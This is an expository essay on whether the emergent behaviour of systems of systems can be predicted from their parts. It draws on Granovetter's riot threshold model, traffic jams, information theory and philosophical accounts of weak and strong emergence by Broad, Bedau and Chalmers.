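# Emergence in systems of systems: can the behaviour of the whole be predicted from the design of its parts?

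## Parts, wholes and the meanings of "predict"

A system of systems is a large system whose parts are themselves systems that could each do something useful alone. Each part's owner still runs it at least partly for the owner's own purposes. The Internet and a country's air defence network are examples. Engineers join systems in this way because the whole can do things that no part does alone. They call such properties of the whole emergent, though they do not all define the word the same way.

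The whole can also do things that nobody wanted. According to *Systems of Systems (SoS)*, an article in the online Systems Engineering Body of Knowledge (SEBoK), a system of systems may behave unpredictably even when engineers understand each of its parts well. That claim is hard to judge because "predict" can mean several things. Predicting from the parts alone differs from predicting with knowledge of how they are connected, and working out an outcome in advance differs from explaining it afterwards.

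### Systems made of systems

*Definition of System*, from the International Council on Systems Engineering (INCOSE), defines a system as an arrangement of parts that together show behaviour or meaning that the individual parts lack. Each part is a component. An interface is the boundary where components meet and act on each other, for example by exchanging messages, electric power or mechanical force. Facts about components, such as the speed of one car in traffic, belong to the micro level, while facts about the whole, such as the length of a traffic jam, belong to the macro level.

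On this definition, almost anything complicated is a system of systems. Maier (1998), in *Architecting Principles for Systems-of-Systems*, pointed out that a personal computer would qualify, since its disk drive and monitor are systems too. He therefore proposed two tests that a system of systems must pass. Operational independence means that the components can still do useful work for their users if the whole is taken apart. Managerial independence means that the components do operate independently, and that separate organisations acquire them and keep them running for reasons of their own.

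The radars, missile batteries and command centres of an air defence network can and do operate separately, so the network passes both tests if no single authority buys or commands all of it. A single missile fails the tests, however intricate its motor, body and sensor. The parts need not be far apart, and a network that passes could fit on one warship. The same network would fail if one owner ran everything and removed the duplicated equipment that lets the parts work alone. According to Maier, that duplication is also why a system of systems always costs more than a single-purpose system built for the same job.

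Some cases fall in between. When Maier was writing, several national space agencies were building the International Space Station with considerable independence, but most of its modules could do little alone, and none of the others could stay in orbit without one Russian component. Maier considered this mismatch one source of the project's troubles.

Maier also classified systems of systems as directed, collaborative or virtual, according to how much power the central authority has. Dahmann and Baldwin (2008) added a fourth type, "acknowledged", because US defence systems did not fit the other three. These had objectives, managers and money for the whole, as a directed system does, but the component systems kept their own managers and money. ISO/IEC/IEEE's *Systems and software engineering* (2019), the international standard, includes all four types and calls the parts "constituent systems".

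| Type | Power at the centre | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Directed | Managers run the whole for set purposes; constituent systems can work alone but normally follow the centre | Most integrated air defence networks |
| Acknowledged | The whole has a manager, objectives and resources, but changes to a constituent system need its owner's agreement | The US defence systems that Dahmann and Baldwin described |
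| Collaborative | A central body can set standards but cannot compel anyone to follow them | The Internet |
| Virtual | There is no central authority and no agreed purpose | The World Wide Web, national economies |

The labels are approximate. In *Refining Maier's classification of systems of systems*, Sommerville objects that "directed" overstates managers' control, because in practice they always have to negotiate. He would rather classify systems by who makes the governing decisions. Real systems also mix the types and change type over time. The Internet itself began as a directed system under a US defence research agency.

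The type matters for prediction because it affects how much any one person can know or fix in advance. Maier argued that when the constituent systems are highly independent, designers can design only the interfaces. The engineers behind the MPEG video standard, for instance, specified how a player must decompress a video stream and deliberately left the method of compression to competing firms. A designer in that position knows exactly what the interfaces are but very little about some of the parts. The World Wide Web also had published standards, and its planners meant it for exchanging scientific data, but its users found commercial, political and criminal purposes for it.

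### What a prediction starts from, and how it proceeds

A forecaster might start from any of three sets of facts. The smallest covers the parts in isolation, such as a radar's range or a missile's speed. A larger set adds the interaction rules, meaning which parts affect which, how strongly and in what order. In an air defence network, these rules include who passes radar tracks to whom and when a battery may fire without orders. The largest set adds the environment and the starting state, such as the number of incoming aircraft and the batteries already out of action.

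The line between a part and its interactions is less clear than this suggests. A good data sheet lists how a component responds to various inputs, so it contains some facts about interaction, but it does not usually list the inputs that neighbouring components will actually send.

Methods of prediction also differ. Deduction derives the outcome from the facts by argument or calculation. Simulation runs a model of the parts step by step to find the outcome. Extrapolation assumes that a new system will behave as similar ones did before. It is convenient because it needs only a record of earlier wholes and no understanding of their parts, but it can fail without warning when something changes that nobody recorded. Explanation after the fact traces a known outcome back to its causes. It is prediction only in a loose sense, and one check is whether anyone could have written the explanation down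 beforehand.

### Granovetter's two crowds

A model from sociology is simple enough to show the differences between all of these. In *Threshold Models of Collective Behavior*, Granovetter (1978) imagined 100 people in a square who might riot. Each has a threshold, the number of others who must be rioting before that person joins in. The thresholds run from 0 to 99, with one person at each. The person with threshold 0 breaks a window, and the person with threshold 1 joins in. The person with threshold 2 then joins those two, and so on until all 100 are rioting.

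If someone with a threshold of 2 takes the place of the person with a threshold of 1, the instigator still breaks the window, but nobody is willing to be second, and the riot ends with one rioter. The change raises the average threshold from 49.5 to 49.51.

Two groups with the same average threshold can behave differently. *Institutional Harm Through Threshold Cascades* (Harris and Topaz, 2026) compares ten people with thresholds 0 to 9, who all end up acting, with five people at 0 and five at 9, of whom only the five at 0 act. Both groups average 4.5. A group with a lower average can even act less than one with a higher average. *Threshold Models of Collective Behavior II* (Macy and Evtushenko, 2020) describes a group in which everyone has a threshold of 1. They are all far more willing to act than the typical member of Granovetter's first crowd, but none of them ever does, because nobody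 will go first.

Watching each person alone in the square would not help a forecaster tell the two crowds apart, because in both crowds one person breaks a window and ninety-nine do not. The forecaster could instead measure every threshold, perhaps by surrounding each person with hired actors. Even this complete description of the parts does not determine the outcome unless it is combined with the rule that everyone sees everyone else and counts them equally.

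Granovetter showed how much the outcome depends on that rule by letting friends count double. Someone who will join when half the crowd is rioting stays out if 48 of 100 people are rioting and all of them are strangers. But if 20 of the 100 are friends and 15 of those friends are rioting, the weighted count is 63 out of 120, or 52.5 percent, and the person joins. Across a whole crowd, friendships can instead reduce rioting. When Granovetter's colleague Douglas Danforth simulated friendship networks in the first crowd, the most common result for most settings was a single rioter, even though the thresholds had not changed.

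The starting state matters too. If a passer-by throws a stone in the second crowd, two people are visibly rioting, so both people with threshold 2 join and everyone else follows. A designer may not need to know the starting state, though, if it is enough to have a guarantee that covers every initial shock up to a given size. Harris and Topaz prove a condition for such a guarantee. Suppose an outside event can push any *k* members of an institution into harmful behaviour. The condition compares the sum of the *k* strongest influences that others have on each member with the amount needed to tip that person. If the sum is below that amount for every member, the behaviour spreads to nobody. If it reaches that amount for even one member, some shock of that size will spread. With Granovetter's instigator counted as part of the shock, the first crowd fails the test at *k* = 1. The second passes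 at *k* = 1 but fails at *k* = 2, which is why the riot spreads once the passer-by joins the instigator.

Deduction works well here as long as the rules are simple. Let *r*(*t*) be the proportion of the crowd rioting at step *t*, and *F*(*x*) the proportion with thresholds no higher than *x*. Then

*r*(*t* + 1) = *F*(*r*(*t*)),

and the riot stops growing when *r* = *F*(*r*). Macy and Evtushenko put the condition for a full riot in words that a reader can check by hand: for every number *L* from 0 to *N* − 1, more than *L* people must have thresholds of *L* or less. In the second crowd this breaks at *L* = 1, where only one person qualifies. Friendship networks were another matter. Granovetter reports repeated failures to derive the distribution of outcomes analytically, which is why the group turned to simulation. The facts were of the same kind in both cases, and what changed was whether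 anyone could find a shortcut through them.

Extrapolation predicts riots poorly. Suppose one percent of a city's population has each threshold from 0 to 99, and crowds of 100 gather at random. In a crowd that mirrored the city exactly, everyone would riot. But random crowds have gaps in their thresholds, and Granovetter calculated that about half of them would produce one rioter or none. Last month's quiet crowd is therefore poor evidence about the next one, even if the city hasn't changed. Extrapolating from a trend can fail too. If thresholds follow a bell curve with an average of 25, the final number of rioters rises gradually to about six as the spread widens, then jumps to nearly 100 when the standard deviation passes roughly 12.2, with no sign of the jump in the earlier figures.

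A forecaster who cannot predict one crowd may still be able to deduce the odds. Fontanari (2026), in *Exact Solution of Granovetter's Threshold Model for a Finite Population*, took a crowd of *N* people with one certain instigator and drew the other thresholds at random, with all values equally likely. The probability that exactly *k* people end up acting is

*P*(*k*) = C(*N* − 1, *k* − 1) × *k*^(*k* − 2) / *N*^(*k* − 1) × (1 − *k*/*N*)^(*N* − *k*),

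where C counts the ways of choosing *k* − 1 recruits from the *N* − 1 others. For 100 people this gives a 1 percent chance that everyone acts and a 37 percent chance that only the instigator does. On average about 12 people act, a figure that describes few actual crowds. For other spreads of thresholds Fontanari's exact method relies on a recursion, and above about 100 people rounding errors ruin it, so the larger cases again needed simulation.

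Granovetter imagined how newspapers would explain the two outcomes afterwards. Reporters would describe the first crowd as radicals and the second as respectable citizens watching one disturbed troublemaker. Each story fits its outcome, but both are wrong about the people, because 99 of the 100 are the same in both crowds.

Macy and Evtushenko found a case in which the whole is more predictable than its parts. They drew random crowds of 100 with thresholds at the critical spread of 12.2. When people obeyed their thresholds strictly, participation spread to nearly everyone in a quarter of the crowds and stalled in the rest. When people could also drop out again and made occasional mistakes, at an average rate of about 3 percent, the crowds converged on full participation within about 25 steps, because somebody's mistake eventually bridged each gap in the thresholds. Groups of ten produced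 too few mistakes for this, and their outcomes stayed erratic. All these results come from models, so they show what can happen but not how often real crowds or machines behave this way.

### Entropy and mutual information

Two quantities from information theory, the mathematics of communication that Claude Shannon founded, make it possible to say how much a given fact helps. Entropy measures uncertainty about which state a system is in. If a variable *X* takes each value *x* with probability *p*(*x*), its entropy in bits is

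*H*(*X*) = −Σ *p*(*x*) log₂ *p*(*x*).

One toss of a fair coin has an entropy of 1 bit, and three tosses have 3 bits. A coin that always lands heads has zero entropy because its outcome is certain. *A Didactic Journey from Statistical Physics to Thermodynamics* (2024) gives the example of a coin that lands heads 95 percent of the time, for which three tosses have a total entropy of only 0.86 bits.

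Mutual information measures how much knowing one variable reduces uncertainty about another:

*I*(*X*; *Y*) = *H*(*X*) + *H*(*Y*) − *H*(*X*, *Y*),

where *H*(*X*, *Y*) is the entropy of the pair taken together. *Information Fragmentation, Encryption and Information Flow in Complex Biological Networks* (2021) uses the two faces of a single coin as an illustration. The visible face has 1 bit of entropy and so does the hidden one, but the pair also has only 1 bit, since heads above means tails below. Their mutual information is 1 + 1 − 1 = 1 bit, so seeing one face removes all doubt about the other. For two separate fair coins the pair has 2 bits, and the mutual information is 1 + 1 − 2 = 0.

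The same arithmetic applies to Granovetter's crowds. If a fair coin decides which of the two gathers, the outcome, 100 rioters or one, has 1 bit of entropy. A record of how each person behaves alone has 0 bits of mutual information with that outcome, because the record is the same for both crowds. The average threshold to one decimal place also has 0 bits, since it is 49.5 for both. The full list of thresholds has 1 bit. But mutual information only measures how strongly two things are associated, so a forecaster with the list would still need either the interaction rule or a record of earlier crowds to make a prediction.

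## How systems engineers define emergence

A radar can find an aircraft but cannot shoot it down, and a missile battery needs targeting data. Joined in a network, they can defend a city, which is the emergent behaviour the customer pays for. Restating Maier's account in *On the Systems Engineering and Management of Systems of Systems*, Sage and Cuppan (2001) described emergent behaviours as functions and purposes that do not reside in any component system and that fulfil the main purposes for which people build the whole.

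The same interactions also produce unintended behaviour. Maier observed that the Internet's protocols, which work without central control, are very prone to collective effects, and that designers had to choose settings carefully to keep the network from collapsing. In *Emergence in Cyber-Physical Systems-of-Systems (CPSoSs)*, Kopetz, Bondavalli and colleagues sort emergent behaviour by whether the designers expected it and whether it does good or harm. Expected benefits are the normal result of design, and known design rules can prevent expected harm. Unexpected harm is the main problem, so designers try to learn to anticipate as much of it as they can. For example, deadlock, in which computer processes wait for one another forever, was once a mystery but is now a standard topic for students.

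In *Emergence*, an article in the Systems Engineering Body of Knowledge, Adcock, Jackson and colleagues argue that good engineering looks for useful emergence and exploits it, as well as avoiding harm. One of their examples is controlled flight. Wings, engines and a control system cannot achieve it separately, so an aircraft needs all of them, connected in the right way. Controlled flight is therefore an emergent property, though one that engineers can predict. An aircraft's weight is a resultant property, because the designer only has to add up the weights of the parts.

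### A traffic jam with no cause in any one car

An aircraft is an easy case because one manufacturer can choose the parts and fix how they connect. Motorway traffic is a harder case. Each car and its driver form a working system, and each driver travels for their own reasons, so the traffic meets Maier's two criteria for a system of systems.

A traffic jam can form on a busy road with every lane open when one driver brakes lightly. The driver behind reacts a moment late and brakes harder, and the next brakes harder still, until some way back the cars stop. Cars at the front then pull away while others arrive at the rear, so the jam moves backwards along the road although every car in it is heading forwards. After half an hour it may contain none of the cars that started it.

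This jam is emergent by Maier's definition because it can't be located in any one car. Whether anyone wanted or expected the jam doesn't matter. The definition is simple to apply, but it doesn't help forecasters because it puts the jam in the same class as controlled flight.

Maier later graded emergent behaviour by what it takes to reproduce it in a model. Simple emergence shows up in simplified models of the components. Weak emergence needs a full simulation, which reproduces it reliably. Strong emergence is consistent with what engineers know about the components, but even detailed simulations reproduce it only erratically. "Spooky" emergence would contradict the known properties of the components, and no simulation could reproduce it. On this scale, controlled flight is simple. The traffic jam is weak if a simulation of drivers reliably produces it, and it would count as simple if someone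 found a formula that reproduced it just as reliably.

### Emergence and surprise

Adcock and colleagues use some of the same words differently. They take three kinds of emergence from the social scientist Scott Page, distinguished mainly by what the designers foresaw. Simple emergence occurs in orderly systems such as aircraft, and Page considers it the only predictable kind. Weak emergence is behaviour that the designers wanted or at least allowed for, although they cannot work out its extent from the components alone. Strong emergence is behaviour that they did not expect and that appears in simulation, in testing or, at worst, in service.

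Whether a traffic jam is weak or strong emergence depends on what the road planner knew. A planner today expects jams and allows for them, so the jam is weak emergence. For a planner who had never seen traffic stop without an obstacle, the first such jam would have been strong emergence and later ones weak. Adcock and colleagues also hold that systems of systems are particularly subject to strong emergence because their parts were designed to operate independently. That is a plausible reason to expect surprises, but they do not report how often surprises occur.

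Systems engineers distinguish between unexpected behaviour that people could have predicted but did not think of and behaviour that nobody could have derived from the parts. Even in the second case, the obstacle may be only practical. Weather, for example, is predictable in theory but too chaotic to forecast beyond a limited accuracy.

Other writers define "strong" emergence differently. Philosophers usually reserve the term for properties that nobody could deduce from the parts even in principle. For Bar-Yam (2004) it means a property found neither in the parts nor in the interactions between them. His example is a string of bits that must always contain an odd number of ones. This rule is a property of the whole set of permitted strings, and no single string reveals it. Fromm's *Types and Forms of Emergence* puts strong emergence at the far end of a range that begins with the intended,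 predictable behaviour of machines. So an engineer who warns of strong emergence in a new rail network may mean only that there will be surprises, but a philosopher could easily take the warning to mean that the network's behaviour can't be deduced from its parts even in principle.

### The "new kind" test

Kopetz and colleagues wanted a definition of emergence that did not depend on the observer's knowledge, and settled on one after discussions at a workshop of AMADEOS, a European research project on systems of systems. They call a phenomenon of the whole emergent if and only if it is of a new kind compared with the phenomena of the isolated parts. It is of a new kind if explaining it takes concepts that do not apply to the isolated parts. They call all other phenomena of the whole resultant.

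A traffic jam is emergent under the definition used by Kopetz and colleagues because it has properties that a lone car lacks, such as a queue and backward movement while the cars drive forwards. The jam would still be emergent if every driver had predicted it. Kopetz and colleagues reject surprise as a criterion because using it would lead two observers who knew different amounts to classify the same event differently.

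They also propose a mechanism in which the cars form the jam and the jam limits how each car can move, making a causal loop between the micro and macro levels. They conjecture that emergent phenomena are likely wherever such a loop exists. Designers can look for these loops before they build anything by tracing who influences whom, but they may miss some of the influences. For example, drivers respond to what they see other cars doing as well as to signals, and a planner's model may leave out that they slow down to stare at an accident on the opposite carriageway.

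For this reason Kopetz and colleagues separate explanation from prediction. They hold that emergent behaviour in an engineered system of systems can in principle be explained. Engineers may still fail to predict it, because they do not know the system's full extent, the exact timing of its interactions or all its hidden channels of influence.

The test's weak point is deciding which concepts describe an isolated part. If the description of a car includes only its weight and engine power, much of ordinary traffic counts as a new kind of behaviour. If it also includes how the driver reacts to a car ahead, it already contains much of what explains the jam. Someone has to decide what the description includes, so the test still depends on the observer's choices, though not on the observer's surprise.

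### How much of the road is in view

In *Emergence is coupled to scope, not level*, Ryan (2006) objects to defining emergence by levels because the reasoning is circular, since theorists identify levels by their emergent properties and then explain emergent properties by levels. Ryan uses scope and resolution instead. Scope is the set of components and the span of time that a description covers. Resolution is the finest distinction that the description can make. A macro description has a wider scope or a coarser resolution than a micro description, or both. A property is emergent if it appears in the macro description but not in the micro one.

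Suppose a traffic centre records the position and speed of every car each second, then turns the records into a map that shows slow stretches in red. The map has the same scope as the records but a coarser resolution. A traffic jam is obvious on the map, but it could also be found from the records alone, because anyone could compute the map from them. Ryan calls such a property weakly emergent and considers it a limitation of the observer. Even if the computation were too long to finish, the limitation would still be in the observer's means of detection.

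A record of one car has a narrower scope, showing only that the car slowed, stopped and moved off. Because the car would have done the same at a toll booth, no amount of studying the record will reveal the jam. Ryan uses the term "novel emergent property" for a property that appears only when the scope widens, and regards such a property as at least partly independent of the observer.

Ryan's clearest example is a method for sharing a secret. In its simplest form, the secret is the height at which a straight line crosses the vertical axis, and several people each know one other point on the line. A single point is compatible with every possible height. In the exact version, which uses arithmetic that wraps round at a large prime number, all the heights remain equally likely, so one point has zero mutual information with the secret. Any two points fix the line and reveal the secret. A traffic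 jam has no such sharp threshold, because nobody can say exactly how many stopped cars make a jam. Ryan allows for such fuzzy properties by setting upper and lower bounds on the scope.

Ryan also explains why sums and averages never count as emergent. Shuffling the cars along the road without changing their speeds would leave the average speed the same, but the jam would disappear because it depends on which cars are next to each other.

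Ryan argues that nobody can predict with certainty a property that has never existed before. Adding up the known properties of the parts cannot produce it, and nonlinear extrapolations from them are never unique. Only an experiment can show which extrapolation is correct, and by then the property exists. Forecasts can still be useful without certainty. Granovetter could deduce that his first crowd would riot, although nobody had ever assembled it, because he had the thresholds and the rule. He could not establish on paper whether real people follow that rule.

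### Emergence as a matter of degree

Axelsson (2022), in *What Systems Engineers Should Know About Emergence*, doubts that dividing emergence into separate kinds is useful. The usual classes depend on how hard it is to deduce the behaviour of the whole from the parts, and difficulty comes in degrees. He would therefore ask how emergent a phenomenon is. Computational complexity theory, which studies how the work in a calculation grows with the size of the problem, could in principle supply the scale. For traffic, size would mean the number of cars and the relations between them. But the theory leaves out constant factors, which could differ greatly between a traffic laboratory with a good model and a driver with a radio.

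Axelsson judges traffic flow to be "most likely" weak emergence in the philosophers' sense, which means that deducing it takes at least a simulation. He describes services that collect reports of jams and reroute drivers. Such a service can use the real road almost as a running simulation and monitor the result. When drivers follow its advice, the state of the whole road changes what individual cars do.

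The definitions agree that the jam is emergent, at least when the comparison is with a single car, and disagree about nearly everything else.

| Definition | Is the jam emergent? | Is it predictable? | Does the answer depend on who is looking? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Maier | Yes, no single car contains it | The definition leaves this open | No |
| Adcock and colleagues | Yes: weak if planners allowed for it, strong if it surprised them | Its occurrence can be, but not its severity from the cars alone | Yes, on what the planners expected |
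| Maier's later scale | Yes, weak if simulations reliably reproduce it | Yes, by simulation | Partly, on which models exist |
| Kopetz and colleagues | Yes, a lone car has nothing of the kind | A separate question; explainable in principle, often hard to predict in practice | Not on their knowledge, but the levels must be fixed first |
| Ryan | Yes compared with one car; only weakly compared with records of every car | Not from one car; a first-ever jam not with certainty | Largely not compared with one car; yes compared with full records |
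| Axelsson | Yes, to some degree | Probably by simulation, at a cost that varies | Yes |

### The dispute over the observer

Axelsson reports two opposed positions on whether emergence depends on an observer. Peter Corning holds that emergent phenomena are real and measurable whether or not anyone is present. Eric Bonabeau and Jean-Louis Dessalles consider objective measures of emergence an illusion and would make the observer part of the concept. Axelsson agrees with Bonabeau and Dessalles, mostly for the practical reason that engineers always work for particular people, and only the effects those people notice decide whether a system has succeeded.

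Much of this disagreement about the jam disappears when its existence and its predictability are treated as separate questions. The cars are stationary whoever is watching, but how hard the jam was to predict depends on the forecaster. The remaining disagreement is about who decides what the parts and the whole are. Kopetz and colleagues take these two levels as given when they apply their test, and they advise choosing the interval between observations partly to suit the observer's purpose. A ten-minute jam may never appear in a road authority's daily averages and still ruin a courier's schedule. Axelsson's case is strongest on this point, because the owners in a system of systems often want different things and divide up the same system differently.

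The dispute matters first because the choice of definition can settle in advance whether emergent behaviour is predictable. If "emergent" means "surprising", nobody can predict emergent behaviour, because any behaviour that someone predicts is no longer emergent. That conclusion follows from the definition alone, so we learn nothing from it about traffic or air defence. But under the "new kind" test, an engineer can forecast an emergent behaviour and be right or wrong.

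The definition of emergence also affects what engineers do. If emergence depends on what a team knows, the remedy is to learn more, and Axelsson recommends staff from varied disciplines, records of past projects and several models of the same system. Kopetz and colleagues focus on the system itself and recommend searching the planned flows of information for causal loops and adding an independent monitor that compares the system's actual state with the intended one. Such a monitor could catch a problem that no one on the team had imagined, provided someone had specified the intended state.

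Calling a failure "emergent" can also make an oversight sound like nobody's fault. In *Emergent Misbehavior*, Rushby (2013) asked whether failures that nobody had predicted from the components, their interactions or the design are emergent or merely unexpected, and answered "Probably the latter". He still thought that treating them as a separate kind might be useful in sufficiently complicated settings. He attributed them to ignorance, such as not knowing everything a component can do or not knowing about requirements that matter only once the parts are together.

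### The word in current standards

Standards writers have partly avoided the problem by not using the word "emergence". According to Axelsson, the INCOSE fellows who defined a system deliberately left the word out and referred instead to behaviour or meaning that the parts lack. The 2019 international standard similarly defines a system of systems by a capability that none of its constituent systems can achieve alone. Both definitions are close to Maier's, and neither depends on whether anyone is surprised. INCOSE's 2015 handbook did use the word, but gave several descriptions that do not quite match. One concerns behaviour that engineers cannot understand from the individual elements alone, and another concerns properties that have meaning only for the whole.

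The May 2025 release of the Body of Knowledge still does not settle whether emergent properties must be unpredictable. Adcock and colleagues quote a philosophical definition on which emergent properties are neither predictable from the parts nor reducible to them, but in the next paragraph they state that such properties may or may not be predictable. They also report that some practitioners use "emergence" only for unexpected properties and call the rest synergy or system-level behaviour, so these practitioners would see no emergence in an aircraft that flies exactly as its designers intended.

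## Weak and strong emergence in philosophy

In *Mechanism and Its Alternatives*, Broad (1925) asked whether living bodies obey the same laws as the chemicals in them, and gave one of the most exact accounts of emergence as unpredictability. Later philosophers have mostly split the idea into weak and strong emergence. A weakly emergent property is usually defined as one that follows from the facts about the parts, though perhaps only through a very long derivation, and a strongly emergent property as one that does not follow from them at all. A faster computer might therefore help a designer predict weakly emergent properties but not strongly emergent ones.

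### Broad's criterion

Suppose a whole consists of parts A, B and C in an arrangement R. Broad called the whole's characteristic properties emergent if nobody could deduce them, even in theory, from the most complete knowledge of A, B and C "in isolation or in other wholes" that lack the arrangement R. He added that the same parts in the same arrangement always produce the same properties. The parts and their arrangement therefore determine what the whole is like, although nobody can work it out from them.

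The words "in other wholes" matter because knowing how parts behave alone is never enough to determine how they behave together. Broad's example was a tank with two taps. An engineer who has measured the flow from each tap can't assume that the tank will fill at the sum of the two rates. If both taps draw on one pipe, each may deliver less when the other is open, and if one runs hot and the other cold, the water changes volume as it mixes. The engineer also needs a law of composition, a rule for how the separate behaviours combine, and can only get one by observing parts in combination.

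A clock does not count as emergent, because someone who has never seen one can learn about springs and wheels from other machines and then deduce how it will run. It would count if the criterion mentioned only isolated parts. Broad contrasted the clock with silver chloride. As far as anyone knew in 1925, no study of silver, chlorine or their other compounds would reveal its properties, so chemists had to examine a sample. They could then predict how the next sample would behave. Emergence in this sense rules out deducing the behaviour of the whole from its parts, but not predicting it from experience of the whole.

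For a designer, the "other wholes" include test rigs, earlier systems and the hired actors who might surround each person in Granovetter's square. A trial with one radar and one missile battery is a good guide to a network of forty only if the same law of composition holds in both. Broad also described the failure in terms of "latent" properties, which a part shows only in the presence of some particular other part. A data sheet cannot list such a property until someone has tried the combination.

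### What happened to the chemical examples

Broad imagined a "mathematical archangel" who could do any calculation and see atoms directly, to separate emergent properties from those that are only hard to predict. If chemical properties were emergent, even the archangel could not predict the properties of silver chloride without observing a sample. But if all atoms consisted of charged particles that obeyed the same laws in every combination, the archangel could deduce the chemistry of ammonia, but not its smell. Broad left open which of these two accounts of chemistry was true.

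Within a few years, quantum mechanics had supplied laws of the required sort, and scientists were using them to explain how atoms bond. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Emergent Properties* lists quantum chemistry among the developments that made emergentism less popular soon after Broad wrote. The philosopher Brian McLaughlin argued that such advances, rather than any philosophical mistake, caused the movement's decline. Hilbert and Sartenaer dispute that history in *The Rise and Fall of a Myth about British Emergentism*. They attribute the decline to philosophical critics, who called the idea incoherent or saw no reason to believe it, and argue that most thinkers of the time considered early quantum mechanics favourable to emergentism.

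One of those criticisms was that the laws of motion also come from experience, so there was no reason to treat them differently from the laws of chemistry. Broad had largely answered this. He agreed that only experiment could establish how forces combine, but pointed out that the rule, once found, had held in very different material systems. Nobody had found a comparable rule for compounds.

The chemical cases are now a warning against arguing from "nobody can deduce this" to "nobody ever could", because the deductions had to wait for a better theory of the parts. But the success of quantum mechanics does not mean that all of chemistry now follows from physics. Scerri notes in *A Commentary on Robin Hendry's Views on Molecular Structure* that compounds with the same formula but different structures have identical Hamiltonians (the energy expressions from which quantum mechanics calculates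 a system's behaviour). Acetone and propionaldehyde, which Broad mentioned, are such a pair. Molecular structure therefore does not strictly follow from the theory.

This gap does not make silver chloride emergent by Broad's criterion. Under that criterion, the forecaster knows the arrangement of the parts and has to predict the properties of the whole, whereas the gap is in deriving the arrangement. An engineer who drew the wiring diagram already knows the arrangement. But in a system of systems, where owners join, leave and reconnect as they please, the arrangement may be one of the things to predict.

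### Properties that add up and properties that need simulation

Even when deduction is possible, the amount of work varies greatly. An aggregate, such as the weight of a convoy of lorries, takes the least. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy lists the philosopher William Wimsatt's conditions for an aggregate as associativity, commutativity, inter-substitutivity, linearity, and invariance under decomposition and reaggregation. Adding up the lorries in a different order or grouping doesn't change the convoy's total weight, nor does swapping one lorry for an equivalent or splitting up the convoy and re-forming it. The total also rises in proportion to what each lorry carries. Granovetter's riot is far from meeting the linearity condition, since raising one person's threshold by one removed 99 rioters.

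A property can fail these conditions and still be easy to derive, so Bedau's *Downward Causation and the Autonomy of Weak Emergence* defines weak emergence by how a property can be derived. A property of a kind that the parts cannot have is weakly emergent if it can be derived from all the micro facts, but only by simulation, which here means working out the state of every part at every step.

Bedau's main example is the Game of Life, which runs on a grid of cells that are either living or dead. A living cell survives to the next step if two or three of its eight neighbours are alive, and a dead cell comes to life if exactly three are. One starting pattern of five cells, the R pentomino, keeps changing for 1,103 steps and then settles into debris that fits in a region of 51 by 109 cells. Bedau holds that the only way to find this out is to run the game. He compares it with a game in which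 cells never die and a dead cell comes to life if any neighbour is alive. A single living cell then grows into a square, and anyone can work out without running the game that the square will be 201 cells wide after 100 steps.

Bedau equates weak emergence with computational irreducibility, which means that no method can find the outcome of a process faster than running it step by step. Even an immensely fast calculator would have to go through every step. By this definition, a process is not weakly emergent if a shortcut exists, even if nobody has found it.

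A forecaster may still predict the general kind of outcome. When Bedau changed the Game of Life's rule so that birth and survival both needed exactly three living neighbours, every starting pattern quickly shrank to a few still or blinking shapes. When both needed exactly two, a chaotic mass spread over the grid from almost any start. Someone who has watched a few runs can predict the shrinking or the spreading, but not which cells will be alive. The original rule has no such typical outcome, and changing one cell can change the whole pattern that follows.

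The definition depends on a firm distinction between simulation and other reasoning, which is hard to draw. Even the R pentomino requires both. The simulation ends at step 1,103, but no finite run can show that the pattern will never grow after that. Showing this takes an ordinary mathematical proof about the remaining shapes. A defender can answer that the simulation was still unavoidable up to that point, but then "only by simulation" means "not without simulation".

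To simulate a real system, modellers must first decide how to divide it up. Traffic, for example, has no built-in cells or time steps. A modeller could treat each car as one unit or model the driver and the engine separately, and any choice of time step leaves something out. Almost any calculation could count as a simulation if modellers may divide the system however they like, but if they must leave nothing out, they would have to duplicate the real traffic. Bedau accepts that weak emergence comes in degrees and depends on the chosen levels, which makes the definition more realistic but less precise.

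Behaviour that is derivable may still be unpredictable, because Bedau's micro facts include everything that enters the system from outside and every chance event within it. A simulation given these facts can reproduce last Friday's traffic, but nobody yet knows the facts for next Friday.

### Strong emergence and consciousness

In *Varieties of Emergence*, Chalmers (2002) calls a phenomenon strongly emergent if truths about it are not deducible, even in principle, from truths about the lower level. He calls it weakly emergent if it is unexpected given the lower-level rules, so his weak emergence, unlike Bedau's, depends on the observer. Bedau and Chalmers would both call many patterns in the Game of Life weakly emergent.

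Chalmers believes that consciousness is the only clear case of strong emergence. He argues that a colour-blind scientist who knew every physical fact about brains still could not deduce what it is like to see red. He also finds it logically coherent that a world physically identical to ours might contain no consciousness. Both arguments rely on judgements about what is deducible or conceivable, and the history of chemistry is a reason to be careful with such judgements. But chemistry and consciousness are not quite alike. Broad thought that chemistry might one day prove deducible, yet he was sure that the smell of ammonia would not, because the archangel could predict every change in the nose and nerves and still not know that a smell came with them.

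Consciousness can be strongly emergent in this sense and still follow laws. Chalmers expects an exact copy of a conscious brain to be conscious too, because he thinks basic laws connect physical states to experience. He compares them to Broad's "trans-ordinal" laws, which link one level of organisation to the next. Someone who knew these laws could predict experience from the state of a brain, but could not have derived the laws from physics.

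Chalmers thinks chemistry, biology and economics are different, because a being with unlimited reasoning power could deduce them from all the physical facts together with the facts about consciousness. Those physical facts cover all of space and time, including the future, so this helps a forecaster less than it seems to. Chalmers also considers the forecaster's position, in which only the low-level laws and the starting state are available. Deduction from these could fail if certain large-scale arrangements had effects that the ordinary laws don't cover. He knows of no compelling evidence for such effects, and suggests that measurement in quantum mechanics is the most likely place to find them.

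### Can the whole act on its parts?

Philosophers call an effect of the whole on its own parts, such as a traffic jam slowing a car, downward causation. The philosopher Jaegwon Kim argued that the whole cannot add any causal power of its own in this way. Applied to the jam, the argument that Bedau reports runs as follows:

1. The jam exists only because of how the cars are placed and moving.
2. Suppose that the jam makes one particular car brake.
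3. Events at the micro level have sufficient causes at the micro level. Here these are the brake lights ahead and the driver's reaction to them.
4. The braking therefore has a complete cause without the jam.
5. If the jam worked towards a different result, it would violate the laws that govern the parts. If it worked towards the same result, it would add nothing.
6. The more basic cause wins, so the jam has no causal power beyond that of the cars.

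Bedau replies that this does not threaten weak emergence. The jam is just cars acting on one another over time, so it cannot compete with them. Describing the jam can still be informative. If a transit strike pushes traffic above a critical density, everyone will be late whichever cars are on the road, and a list of what each car did would not show that.

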